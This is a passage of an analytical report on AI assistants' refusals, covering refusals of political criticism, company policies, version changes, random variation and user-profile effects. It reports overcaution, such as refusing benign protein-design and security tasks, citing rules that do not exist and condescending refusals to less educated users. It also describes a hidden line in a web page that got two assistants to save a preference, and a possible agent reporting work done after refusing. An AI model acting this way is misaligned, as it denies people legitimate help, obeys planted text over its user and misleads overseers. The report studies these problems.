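| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models showed little or no difference, and the other five showed differences of 26 to 43 percentage points, so the average of 20 points doesn't describe any of them well. The overall averages imply that the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, refused roughly two-thirds of the requests about restrictive places between them. Opus 4.1 also refused about 55% of the requests about permissive places, so it was reluctant to criticise either kind of place.

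This kind of refusal is easy to miss. A tester who asked only about British and American leaders would have concluded that Llama never refused to write political criticism. GPT-5.2 would have looked much stricter than Llama, although it treated the two groups of countries almost equally. Over-refusal tests such as XSTest aren't designed to detect whether a model treats Donald Trump differently from Xi Jinping.

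#### The reasons the models gave

Some models cited rules they didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi, once claiming that it couldn't criticise any political leader, but wrote all five about Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the Thai king. The Oversight Board found no sign that the supposed rules about world leaders existed, and warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. A user who believes the explanation may give up, even though another assistant, or the same one on another attempt, would write the flyer.

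Some of the refusals may have been a reasonable response to the risk of arrest, because the flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, where someone would presumably hand the flyers out. The Board argues that the same refusals would affect a demonstrator in Brisbane who wanted to protest against China or Saudi Arabia. That demonstrator would probably mention Brisbane, and the study didn't test whether this would change the response. The limerick request mentioned no protest, so refusals to write limericks are better evidence that models apply one country's speech laws to people in another, though the models refused limericks less often than flyers.

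Even if the danger is real, an assistant could write the flyer instead of refusing, and warn that handing it out in Thailand might lead to prison. That would leave the decision to the person taking the risk. It would also be more useful to Thai exiles, who may know the law much better than the model can describe it.

Whether a country's laws were restrictive or permissive made no significant difference to how often the models refused to give an opinion, which was 41% of the time for both groups. They also refused more than 90% of requests to satirise or justify violence in each group. But when the models answered whether there were good reasons to protest, they were more likely to say no for the restrictive countries. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest there, 57% mentioned risk in the answer or the reasoning behind it, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive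 countries. Many of the models therefore seem to have treated the question of whether a protest was justified as one about whether it was safe.

#### The exception of Taiwan

Local law doesn't fully explain these refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with permissive speech laws. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with Taiwan and China as sensitive.

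The Board's breakdown for Taiwan also seems to attach some figures to the wrong models. It lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but elsewhere the report shows that this model refused no critical material. Rearranging the figures to match the rest of the report assigns the 25% to DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more plausible for a model from a Chinese company. The apparent error doesn't affect the main averages.

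The cause of the wider pattern is unknown. It could come from a model's training data, from later training meant to make the model cautious, or from a deliberate restriction. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in *Nature* that supports the first explanation. The study found that text influenced by governments can affect American models through their training data, but found no evidence that those governments had set out to influence chatbots. A company could therefore pass on a government's restrictions without being asked to.

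### What the companies' policies say

One of the Board's borderline requests is for a protest flyer that criticises the king of Thailand. Writing the flyer is legal in Australia, but distributing it in Thailand could be a crime, and the assistant may not know where the user is.

OpenAI's Model Spec allows political persuasion aimed at a broad audience, but not content designed to manipulate particular people or groups. That rule would allow an ordinary protest flyer. The Model Spec also requires the assistant to comply with applicable laws, which leaves open whether Thai law applies to someone in Australia.

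Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, relies more on judgement. Claude is supposed to imagine the whole range of people who might send a message and choose the response that would be best across all of them, weighing values that include political freedom and the rule of law. For this request, those people might include exiles, students, journalists and a few protesters in Bangkok who would be in real danger. Most of them would be better off with the flyer and a warning, but a model that gave more weight to the protesters could refuse. Anthropic published the current constitution in January 2026, after it released both Claude models the Board tested, so their refusals don't show how well the document works.

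Google's guidelines for the Gemini app aim for it to be as helpful as possible without causing real-world harm or offence. The categories they list include dangerous activities, harassment and incitement, but not criticism of a ruler. A cautious reader could still treat the danger to protesters as real-world harm. xAI's policy is the most permissive of the four. According to the Oversight Board, the company aims to "maximize" users' control, which favours writing the flyer.

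All four companies also tell their users not to break local laws. That makes users responsible for how they use a flyer, but it doesn't clearly require the assistant to refuse to write one.

The models' behaviour only partly matches these policies. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer, as xAI's policy would suggest. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused four of the five requests that named the Thai king, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The two Claude models also differed greatly. A company's written policy therefore can't fully explain how its models behave, and training probably matters at least as much.

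Policies seem to predict responses better when a user asks for a political opinion. The Board notes that Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and the company's models often declined to give a yes or no answer. When the Board asked whether to support the Japanese government, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that no simple answer was appropriate, while Grok 4 Fast replied "No". Either response could be reasonable, depending on whether the user wants help thinking through the question or asked for a one-word answer.

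Products can also differ for reasons that have little to do with values. Meta AI's filter works before its model can answer, and ChatGPT's app may use a different model from the one developers use. Perplexity is built to search the web, so it may handle a question about a public building like any other search. Differences in accuracy add to the variation, because an assistant that misinterprets a request can't apply even a good policy to it correctly.

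### Separate policies or a common floor

Variation between assistants has some advantages. A chatbot for teenagers should probably refuse some requests that a tool for police investigators should answer. Nobody knows the best policy for every borderline request, and if companies try different approaches, users and researchers can compare the results. Variation also protects people from a single company's mistakes. An Australian who can't get a flyer criticising a foreign leader from Claude Sonnet 4.5 can get one from Grok, but neither would write it if both followed a rule against such criticism.

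But the same variation weakens protection against serious harm. Someone determined to plan an attack needs only one assistant that will help, and refusals by the others may delay them by only a few minutes. Steel and colleagues point out that software built on a model through its API inherits the model's basic level of safety, so a model with weak safeguards can affect many products whose users have never heard of it.

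Steel and colleagues also argue that competition corrects excessive refusals but not harmful answers. A company that refuses too much loses customers, but it rarely loses one when its chatbot harms someone, and often nobody else finds out about the harm. Their claim about harmful answers is persuasive. Their claim about refusals is less so, because competition works only if people notice what they are missing. Biologists complained when Claude Fable 5 blocked their questions, whereas few customers would notice that an assistant criticises the British king but not the Thai one.

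Companies can also set bad thresholds for decisions other than refusals. Before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold for a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI later lowered the threshold, according to Steel and colleagues. This decision was about reporting a user, so it is only indirect evidence about what chatbots should refuse, but it shows the danger of letting each company define a serious threat for itself.

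A common floor would require every company to provide a minimum level of protection and leave them free to differ above it. Bill C-34 takes this approach by giving chatbot services safety duties backed by an independent regulator. CCDH wants the European Union to do something similar by bringing chatbots under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Claude and Meta AI resisted most of the McGill team's attempts, which suggests that such a floor is technically possible.

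A minimum standard would do little to stop a capable attacker who can run a downloadable model with no safeguards, but it could do much more for a distressed 14-year-old who uses whichever chatbot is already on their phone and is unlikely to try four others. That is a good reason to concentrate on harms such as encouraging self-harm and helping someone who has shown violent intent, where even the most permissive company would find it hard to defend answering.

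The main danger is that governments could extend the floor to cover more requests. Thailand could use the same kind of law to require every chatbot to refuse to criticise its king, and a company might find it simpler to apply that rule worldwide. A floor defined only by what a chatbot must refuse would also reward blunt filters, as the McGill and CCDH tests do. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping the list of harms short and testing legitimate requests on the same subjects. A company would then fail if its chatbot helped someone plan an attack or refused to tell a parent how to recognise the signs of self-harm. It would also help if companies disclosed government requests that affect their models and told users when a law or policy has led to a refusal, as the Oversight Board proposes.

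On balance, there is a stronger case for a narrow set of minimum rules for all assistants than for leaving everything to the companies, because the worst failures in these tests involved children and clear signs of danger. The case for uniform rules on everything else is weak, because reasonable people disagree about political opinions, dual-use research and how much risk an adult may take. If every assistant had to give the same answer, people who were wrongly refused by one could not turn to another.

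## How one assistant's refusals change

The same assistant can refuse a request one day and answer it the next. The company may have released a new version, or the same version may have produced a different reply by chance. The assistant may also have received different instructions or responded to information about the user. The user usually can't tell which of these happened. Trying again may work if the refusal was due to chance, but probably won't if the company has tightened its rules.

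### New versions

Weidener and colleagues compared three successive versions of Claude Opus on RefusalBench's 141 prompts. They counted a prompt as refused if most of its five replies were refusals. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more. Twenty-one of the 23 were benign, and the other two asked for software to analyse data on dangerous pathogens. Eight of the benign prompts were about designing a protein that binds to a chosen target, a common task in drug development.

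The difference between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Over 703 matched attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 112 times where 4.6 had answered, and answered only once where 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused only three attempts that the other answered.

Weidener and colleagues reasonably call the change a regression, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test couldn't have detected an improvement. If Anthropic tightened its safeguards to catch disguised requests, for example, RefusalBench wouldn't show the benefit. Opus 4.8 later reversed part of the increase.

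A version of Claude that is strict on one subject may be relaxed on another. In *I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026), a technology columnist who writes fiction and asks about religion and philosophy says that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave him the least trouble, and that he had more problems with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. These are one user's impressions, but they show why a protein designer and a novelist could disagree about whether an upgrade made Claude stricter.

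### Changes without an announcement

Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman to detect changes in models' refusals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). About every two weeks, the system prompts each model to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as abortion, religion and policing. All the models it tested in the summer of 2025 now have successors.

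| Model | Average refusal rate, September 2025 | Pages refused in some rounds but not others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.55% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 0.22% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.99% |

DeepSeek refused almost the same pages every time, perhaps because many of its refusals were error codes, which suggests a fixed filter. The two OpenAI models were less consistent. GPT-5's refusal rate is low partly because AI Watchman doesn't count replies that change or omit some of the text without saying so, and GPT-5 gave more of these than older models did.

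The reasons the models gave for refusing were not very informative. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the length of the text. It gave this reason for not repeating a long page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it repeated a longer page in more than 380 other cases.

Refusal rates for some subjects changed abruptly. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. OpenAI announced no change in its policy on abortion. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication the same week, but Dai and colleagues can only speculate about a connection.

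The percentages make these changes look larger than they were. GPT-5's 20%, for example, was two pages. And because AI Watchman follows 421 topics, a few will probably jump by chance in any round.

The team therefore sent GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each. The model openly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. If the refusal rate for "Abortion" had always been 88%, an earlier round would have had only a 12% chance of recording no refusal, so the model's behaviour probably did change. But GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although AI Watchman had never recorded a refusal for that page, so a single attempt every two weeks can evidently miss a high refusal rate.

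### Repeated attempts

Replies vary by chance because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a temperature of zero is meant to remove it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt with five different random seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. Even at a temperature of zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts got both refusals and answers, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, between 12% and 24% did.

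Some of this variation came from the grading. For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 prompts that switched at temperature zero did so only because the judge was inconsistent. The models reliably refused most of the prompts, and the switching mostly occurred on a smaller group of borderline ones. The overall refusal rate can therefore stay steady while individual users get different results.

Grush asked Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude refused, even after he explained that the story was fiction. When he used the same prompts in a new chat, Claude wrote the scenario. The difference may have been due to chance, or Claude may have kept refusing in the first chat because the model received its earlier refusals along with each new message.

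### Different instructions

Weidener and colleagues also tested how a developer's instructions affect refusals by five models, using 12 prompts from each of their three risk levels. The table gives the share of replies that were refusals.

| Model | No instructions | "You are a senior researcher" | "The user is a credentialed researcher" | "When in doubt, refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
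| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |

The Claude models' overall refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the other models' rates changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. The Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt whatever the instructions were, so their rates could change only on benign prompts, where Sonnet's varied by 20 points and Opus's by almost 17. The other models' rates changed mainly when the instructions told them to refuse if in doubt. Nova Pro's and Mistral's rates didn't change in the other three conditions.

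Sonnet refused 61.7% of the benign prompts when the instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher, compared with 41.7% with no instructions. Campbell and colleagues saw something similar when students mentioned that they had permission to do security work. The Sonnet evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only 12 prompts. The margins of error for the two rates overlap, although the paper reporting them states that they don't.

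The instruction to refuse when in doubt also led Nova Pro to refuse many benign prompts. It refused 156 of 180 attempts. Only 120 of the 180 involved borderline or dual-use prompts, so it must have refused at least 36 of the 60 benign attempts, or 60%.

The figures for DeepSeek R1 are the least certain. One of the judges wrongly labelled many long, detailed answers as non-responses, so the team left non-responses out of the count. Including them would raise R1's refusal rate without instructions from 15.0% to 93.3%.

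Instructions can also increase refusals even when they don't mention safety. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that organisations can run on their own computers. The researchers added text that placed the model in a supreme court, then sent requests about five sensitive subjects, including violence and sex. In French, total refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 84 to 232. Gemma 4 and Apertus also refused more, while Qwen 3 still refused almost nothing. A model that avoids these subjects would be poorly suited to court work, because criminal cases often involve them.

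The name of the underlying model is therefore a weak guide to what a product built on it will refuse. If the product's own instructions caused a refusal, the company that wrote them is the one to complain to. Refusals by the model or its filters are harder to fix. For example, a company that makes laboratory software can tell Claude that its customers are scientists, but Claude's filters may still block their requests.

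### Different users

People also tell assistants about themselves, and some products save that information for later conversations. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether such details affect the answers. They put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and varied the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

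Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the user's biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. Claude used condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users. It sometimes told them a question was outside their life experience, even though it answered the same question correctly for other users. It also declined to discuss subjects such as nuclear power and women's health with some less educated users from Iran or Russia.

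On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. The effect of nationality was less consistent. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians but not for Chinese people, and the other two models showed essentially no difference.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may have been caricatures. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. The models were long out of date by February 2026, when MIT News described them as state of the art.

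#### Tests on newer models

More recent evidence from *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) concerns missing information rather than refusals. Cahyono tested five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 100 everyday questions whose answers needed a particular warning or fact. Each model also received saved notes about the user.

A note that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia made little difference. The largest effect was for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which left out something critical 8 percentage points more often when the note said the user spoke English as a second language. The small differences are encouraging, but one plain sentence is a much weaker cue than the MIT team's biographies, so the two studies don't show that newer models have solved the problem.

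A saved preference for short, simple answers had a much larger effect.

| Answers that left out something critical | Without the preference | With the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Depending on the model, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. People who find English or reading difficult are presumably more likely to ask for short answers, so they could get fewer warnings even from an assistant that ignores their education and nationality.

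The preference may not even come from the user. When a web page they were summarising contained a line asking AI assistants to save it, Gemini and DeepSeek always did. In one later conversation, Gemini told someone with an attached garage to put a petrol generator "under an eave or awning" and did not warn them about carbon monoxide. Such pages barely affected GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, so companies can evidently prevent this.

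Cahyono didn't show that the omissions lead to harm. AI models wrote and checked the questions, and no subject expert reviewed them. When another model played the user, its plans were rarely worse after an incomplete answer, but that model could fill the gaps with information a human user might not have, such as the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning.

#### Language

The way someone writes can affect the answer too. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens gave 34 models requests for writing help, worded in more or less fluent English. Weaker vocabulary and organisation in the request led to weaker writing in the reply, though the models didn't copy spelling mistakes. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The effects are small, and the study didn't include technical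 advice. A language model produced the less fluent requests by translating Chinese ones, so they may not closely resemble what real learners write.

Outright refusals of medical questions vary little between languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages and found that GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The quality of answers can still differ between languages, however. For example, GPT-5.4's phone repair advice was much less safe in Bangla than in English.

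A chatbot can also answer a request in one language that it rightly refuses in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request for help with a deepfake advertisement that used someone's likeness without permission. Two models refused the request in English but answered it in Telugu, a language of southern India. This single example can't show how common the problem is.

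None of these studies tested whether an assistant treats people differently because of their politics.

### Defects and corrections

A rise or fall in refusals can be an improvement or a mistake, depending on which requests it affects. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro, it refused many more dangerous prompts but hardly any more harmless ones, which looks like a correction. Anthropic's August revision of Fable 5 also seems mainly a correction, because it let through ordinary questions about lab results and symptoms. On the available evidence, the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 looks like a defect, since nearly all the new refusals were of harmless requests.

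Random variation is harder to defend, because it stops the least determined people most often. Suppose an assistant refuses a dangerous request three times out of four. Someone who asks three times has a 58% chance (1 − 0.75^3) of getting at least one answer, while an honest person with a similar-looking question may give up after one refusal.

An assistant is justified in answering users differently when what it knows about them changes what a good answer would be. It should give someone with an attached garage a different answer about generators, and it can reasonably help a verified security professional with work that it declines for strangers. It should not leave out a carbon monoxide warning because a user left school at 15, since the gas is just as dangerous to them. A developer's instructions can also be a legitimate reason for different answers. A homework app for children may avoid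 subjects that an adult's assistant discusses, but it should tell users about this limit.

### How to check what changed

Someone with a legitimate question can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|
| Chance, or the earlier conversation | Send the same words in a new chat |
| Saved information about the user | Look through the saved memories, or turn memory off and ask again |
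| The product's instructions | Ask the same question in the model maker's own app |
| A new version | Compare the model's name with the one that answered before |

These checks are rough because answers also vary by chance between attempts. They also won't reveal a missing warning, but asking the assistant to list the main risks before it gives a short answer may help with that. Cahyono tested a similar method, in which the model first listed the essential points without seeing the notes about the user's preferences. When the user wanted a simple answer, this reduced the share of answers with a critical omission from 23% to 10% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. Simply instructing the models not to leave out important information mostly made them acknowledge that something was missing.

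Testers need to repeat each request more times. If an assistant answered a request ten times out of ten last month and refuses it four times out of ten now, the difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.09 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). Five refusals out of ten would be fairly good evidence of a change (p = 0.03), unless the tester picked that request from hundreds because it had changed the most.

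The test should include both dangerous and legitimate requests, since otherwise testers can't tell whether a change in refusals is a correction or a defect. Testers should also keep the full replies and regrade the old ones whenever they change judges. AI Watchman searches for phrases that the team compiled from each model's first round, so it could miss later refusals that are worded differently.

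## Whether inconsistent refusals harm people seeking information

Someone who is refused by one assistant can usually ask another, so it isn't obvious that inconsistent refusals do any harm. The argument that they do has five steps.

1. Assistants refuse legitimate requests often enough to matter.
2. People often can't tell why they got a refusal, or whether another assistant would answer.
3. They then give up, misstate their purpose or turn to a more permissive source.
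4. That source is sometimes less accurate or less safe.
5. People with harmful aims can switch too, so one company's strictness prevents less harm than it seems to.

If all of this is true, inconsistent refusals burden honest users and provide only limited protection. Some steps in this argument have much better evidence than others.

### How often honest users meet a refusal

Most people rarely encounter refusals. GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of the medical questions in HealMed, and Claude Fable 5's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. But refusals are concentrated among people who work on a few subjects. In the student security competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused 12.2% of legitimate requests. At that rate, someone who asks ten questions a day has about a 73% chance of at least one refusal each day, compared with 0.6% at GPT-5.4's rate for medical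 questions.

The students also met more refusals on urgent work. The models, which date from 2024, refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and 18.9% of those about responding to an attack. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the software used to count refusals classed 50% of a sample of 200 replies as refusals, while human readers classed only 35% that way.

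Refusals may be common in mental health conversations too. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, and 13 had encountered a refusal. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to volunteer, so the share among all such users could be much lower.

### Guessing at the reason

One man in Tang and colleagues' study mentioned to a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He hadn't asked for medical advice, and he felt after the exchange that the chatbot was no longer on his side.

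Another participant preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because with a blunt refusal she at least knew that she had triggered a rule. Users may not be able to tell this from the softer replies that companies have been moving towards.

When the students' messages contained words associated with attacks, the models refused 50.0% of those that also mentioned permission to do the work, compared with 28.7% of those that didn't. A student who was refused and wrongly guessed that mentioning permission would help may therefore have made another refusal more likely.

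Inconsistent refusals are less of a problem for people who know that assistants differ, because trying a second one takes only a minute and many are free. There is little evidence on how many people know this, and someone who thinks a refusal reflects a general rule about AI has no reason to try another assistant.

### What people do next

The best evidence comes from chat logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treated the chance variation in models' refusals as a natural experiment. The study compared people who sent nearly identical first messages to the same model, and checked whether those who were refused were less likely to send another message. It covered 15 models and only messages that moderation software rated at least slightly risky.

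In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of people who continued by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, a net loss of about one in six of the people refused, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was 9.8 points.

People who got refusals from Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than people who got answers. Kireyev attributes only about 3 of those points to the refusal, because people who send risky messages tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies.

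Others persisted. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

The logs don't show what people did after they left. They may have given up, opened a rival assistant or phoned a doctor. The logs also don't show who had a good reason to ask. The models are old, and the logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to ordinary users of current apps.

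Tang and colleagues interviewed six users and found that people respond to refusals in different ways. One came to think that the refusal had been sensible. Another understood the reason but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Six users are too few to show how common each response is.

Companies also switch models when they meet refusals. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, needed to analyse data from a hack by a rogue AI agent. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that leading American models declined the task because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, instead.

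The claim that honest people misstate their purpose has the least support. They have an incentive to, since Campbell and colleagues found that removing a mention of permission made refusals less common. A student who noticed this might learn to tell the assistant less, which would leave it with less information to base its advice on. But nobody counted how many students did so. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) examines whether assistants become more helpful after a refusal if the user clarifies what they want, but language models play the users. These simulated users are told to move to a related question instead of repeating the refused one, and real people may be less cooperative.

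A better study would recruit people who agree to share their web searches and their conversations with every assistant they use, including many security workers, biologists and others whose requests are often refused. A random half of the people due to receive a refusal would instead get an answer from a substitute model, but only on subjects that independent reviewers had approved in advance. The researchers would then record where each person looked for information over the next few days and whether they changed their stated reason for asking. Experts would judge the advice each person ended up with. If 80% of the people who got an answer ended up with sound advice, compared with 70% of those who got a refusal, the study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

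### Whether the next source is worse

A refusal can send someone to a better source, since a pharmacist or a repair manual may be more reliable than any chatbot. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people were better at naming medical conditions when they used their usual methods, such as a web search, than when they used a chatbot. Hugging Face's second choice, GLM-5.2, was also strong. According to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), security researchers rated it level with Anthropic's Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding, though it trailed the American companies' models in other areas.

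The danger is greater if people keep looking until they get an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 exchanges each with an AI system. Some answers were correct, some were false, and most participants also saw refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. The refusals were abstentions, not safety refusals, and the experiment measured satisfaction, not which assistant people would choose. Still, it suggests that someone who tries several assistants might settle for a confident wrong answer.

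The overall effect depends on how many people go where. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 people with the same legitimate question.

| | People | Sound advice | Bad advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If the assistant answers** | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| **If it refuses** | 1,000 | 632 | 68 | 300 |
| Ask a professional or read a manual | 400 | 392 | 8 | 0 |
| Ask a more permissive assistant | 300 | 240 | 60 | 0 |
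| Give up | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The refusal still reduces the number of people who get bad advice, even though the permissive assistant in this example is wrong twice as often as the first one. The larger harm is that 300 people get no advice at all. That matters little if they were only curious, but a great deal if they had a swollen battery or a stranger in their email account. People who stop looking may be a bigger problem than people who end up with a worse source, though the argument usually emphasises the latter.

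### Whether strictness stops dangerous people

Suppose someone with a harmful aim tries four assistants. Three refuse such requests 90% of the time, and the fourth refuses 10% of the time. The chance that at least one answers is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 93%. Making one of the three stricter assistants refuse every time lowers that chance only to 92%, while raising the fourth's refusal rate to 90% lowers it to 34%.

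Open-weight models make this worse because anyone can download them and run them without the maker's filters. Hall argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that only a developer controls. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say these models are closing the gap between Chinese and American AI. An attacker could use GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

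But the calculation assumes that every assistant's answer is equally useful, and the strictest assistant may also be the most capable. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If that was right, a refusal from Fable 5 denied an attacker help that no rival could provide, at least until the rivals caught up. A company with the best model in a dangerous field therefore has a better case for strictness than one whose competitors offer similarly capable models.

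Delay also puts some people off. Kireyev's logs contain only messages that looked risky, so the people who left after a refusal may have included some with bad intentions. The argument holds only if honest people give up easily and dangerous people persist. Such persistence is plausible for someone working for a state weapons programme, but much less so for a teenager acting on an impulse, who may calm down in the time it takes to find another chatbot.

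### Inconsistent or simply too strict

Most of the burden on honest users comes from wrong refusals and would exist even if all assistants behaved identically. When assistants differ, those users can at least try another one, and a biologist who gets a sensible, harmless answer from one assistant has good evidence that another's refusal was unnecessary.

Inconsistency also makes refusals unpredictable, which mainly burdens people who are unfamiliar with the alternatives. Hugging Face knew that GLM-5.2 existed and had the staff to use it, but a pensioner who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not know that a second chatbot would answer.

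Wrong refusals burden people in a few fields and people who don't realise they have alternatives, and one company's strictness achieves little when its rivals' chatbots are just as capable. But the evidence doesn't show that inconsistent refusals leave most users worse off.

### A research project that stops at one step

A person who is refused can rephrase the question, but an automated research project may have no way to recover. Weidener and colleagues point out that when software passes a task through a chain of steps, a refusal at any step ends the whole job. If the model refuses each of eight steps 5% of the time, independently, only 66% of projects (0.95^8) will finish. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent might even report its work complete after a refusal, leaving the system exposed without anyone knowing.

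*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of models declining a whole project. It tested 15 models on nine tasks in computer-aided protein design, including planning the work and using specialist software. Seven models refused every task: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, and GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2. Weidener and colleagues write that three of six models refused everything in the same test, probably because they used an earlier version of the paper that covered fewer models. Most of these models now have successors.

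The refused tasks involved changing a viral protein in ways that could make the virus more dangerous, and the team described the work as dual-use. A public assistant can reasonably refuse such requests, even though a vaccine researcher might have a good reason to make them.

The inconsistency is harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the tasks and produced one of the two best sets of results, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused them all. Upgrading would have stopped a researcher's Sonnet 4 project at the first step. If Sonnet 4.5 was right to refuse, Anthropic had left the same work available through an older model.

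Switching to another company's model would have had mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro, the other leading model, got full marks in all ten attempts on four of the eight practical tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 didn't do so on any task, partly because it often stopped early. The test can't show how much help people lost when the other seven models refused, because nobody knows how well those models would have done.

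Even Gemini 3 Pro had only about a 3% chance of getting all eight practical tasks fully right in one attempt, based on multiplying its success rates on each task, as Cai and colleagues suggest. A skilled person using it would probably do better, since they could notice and correct errors. A beginner might do worse, because the team had already installed the software and supplied correct results from earlier steps. No one made or tested the proteins in a laboratory.

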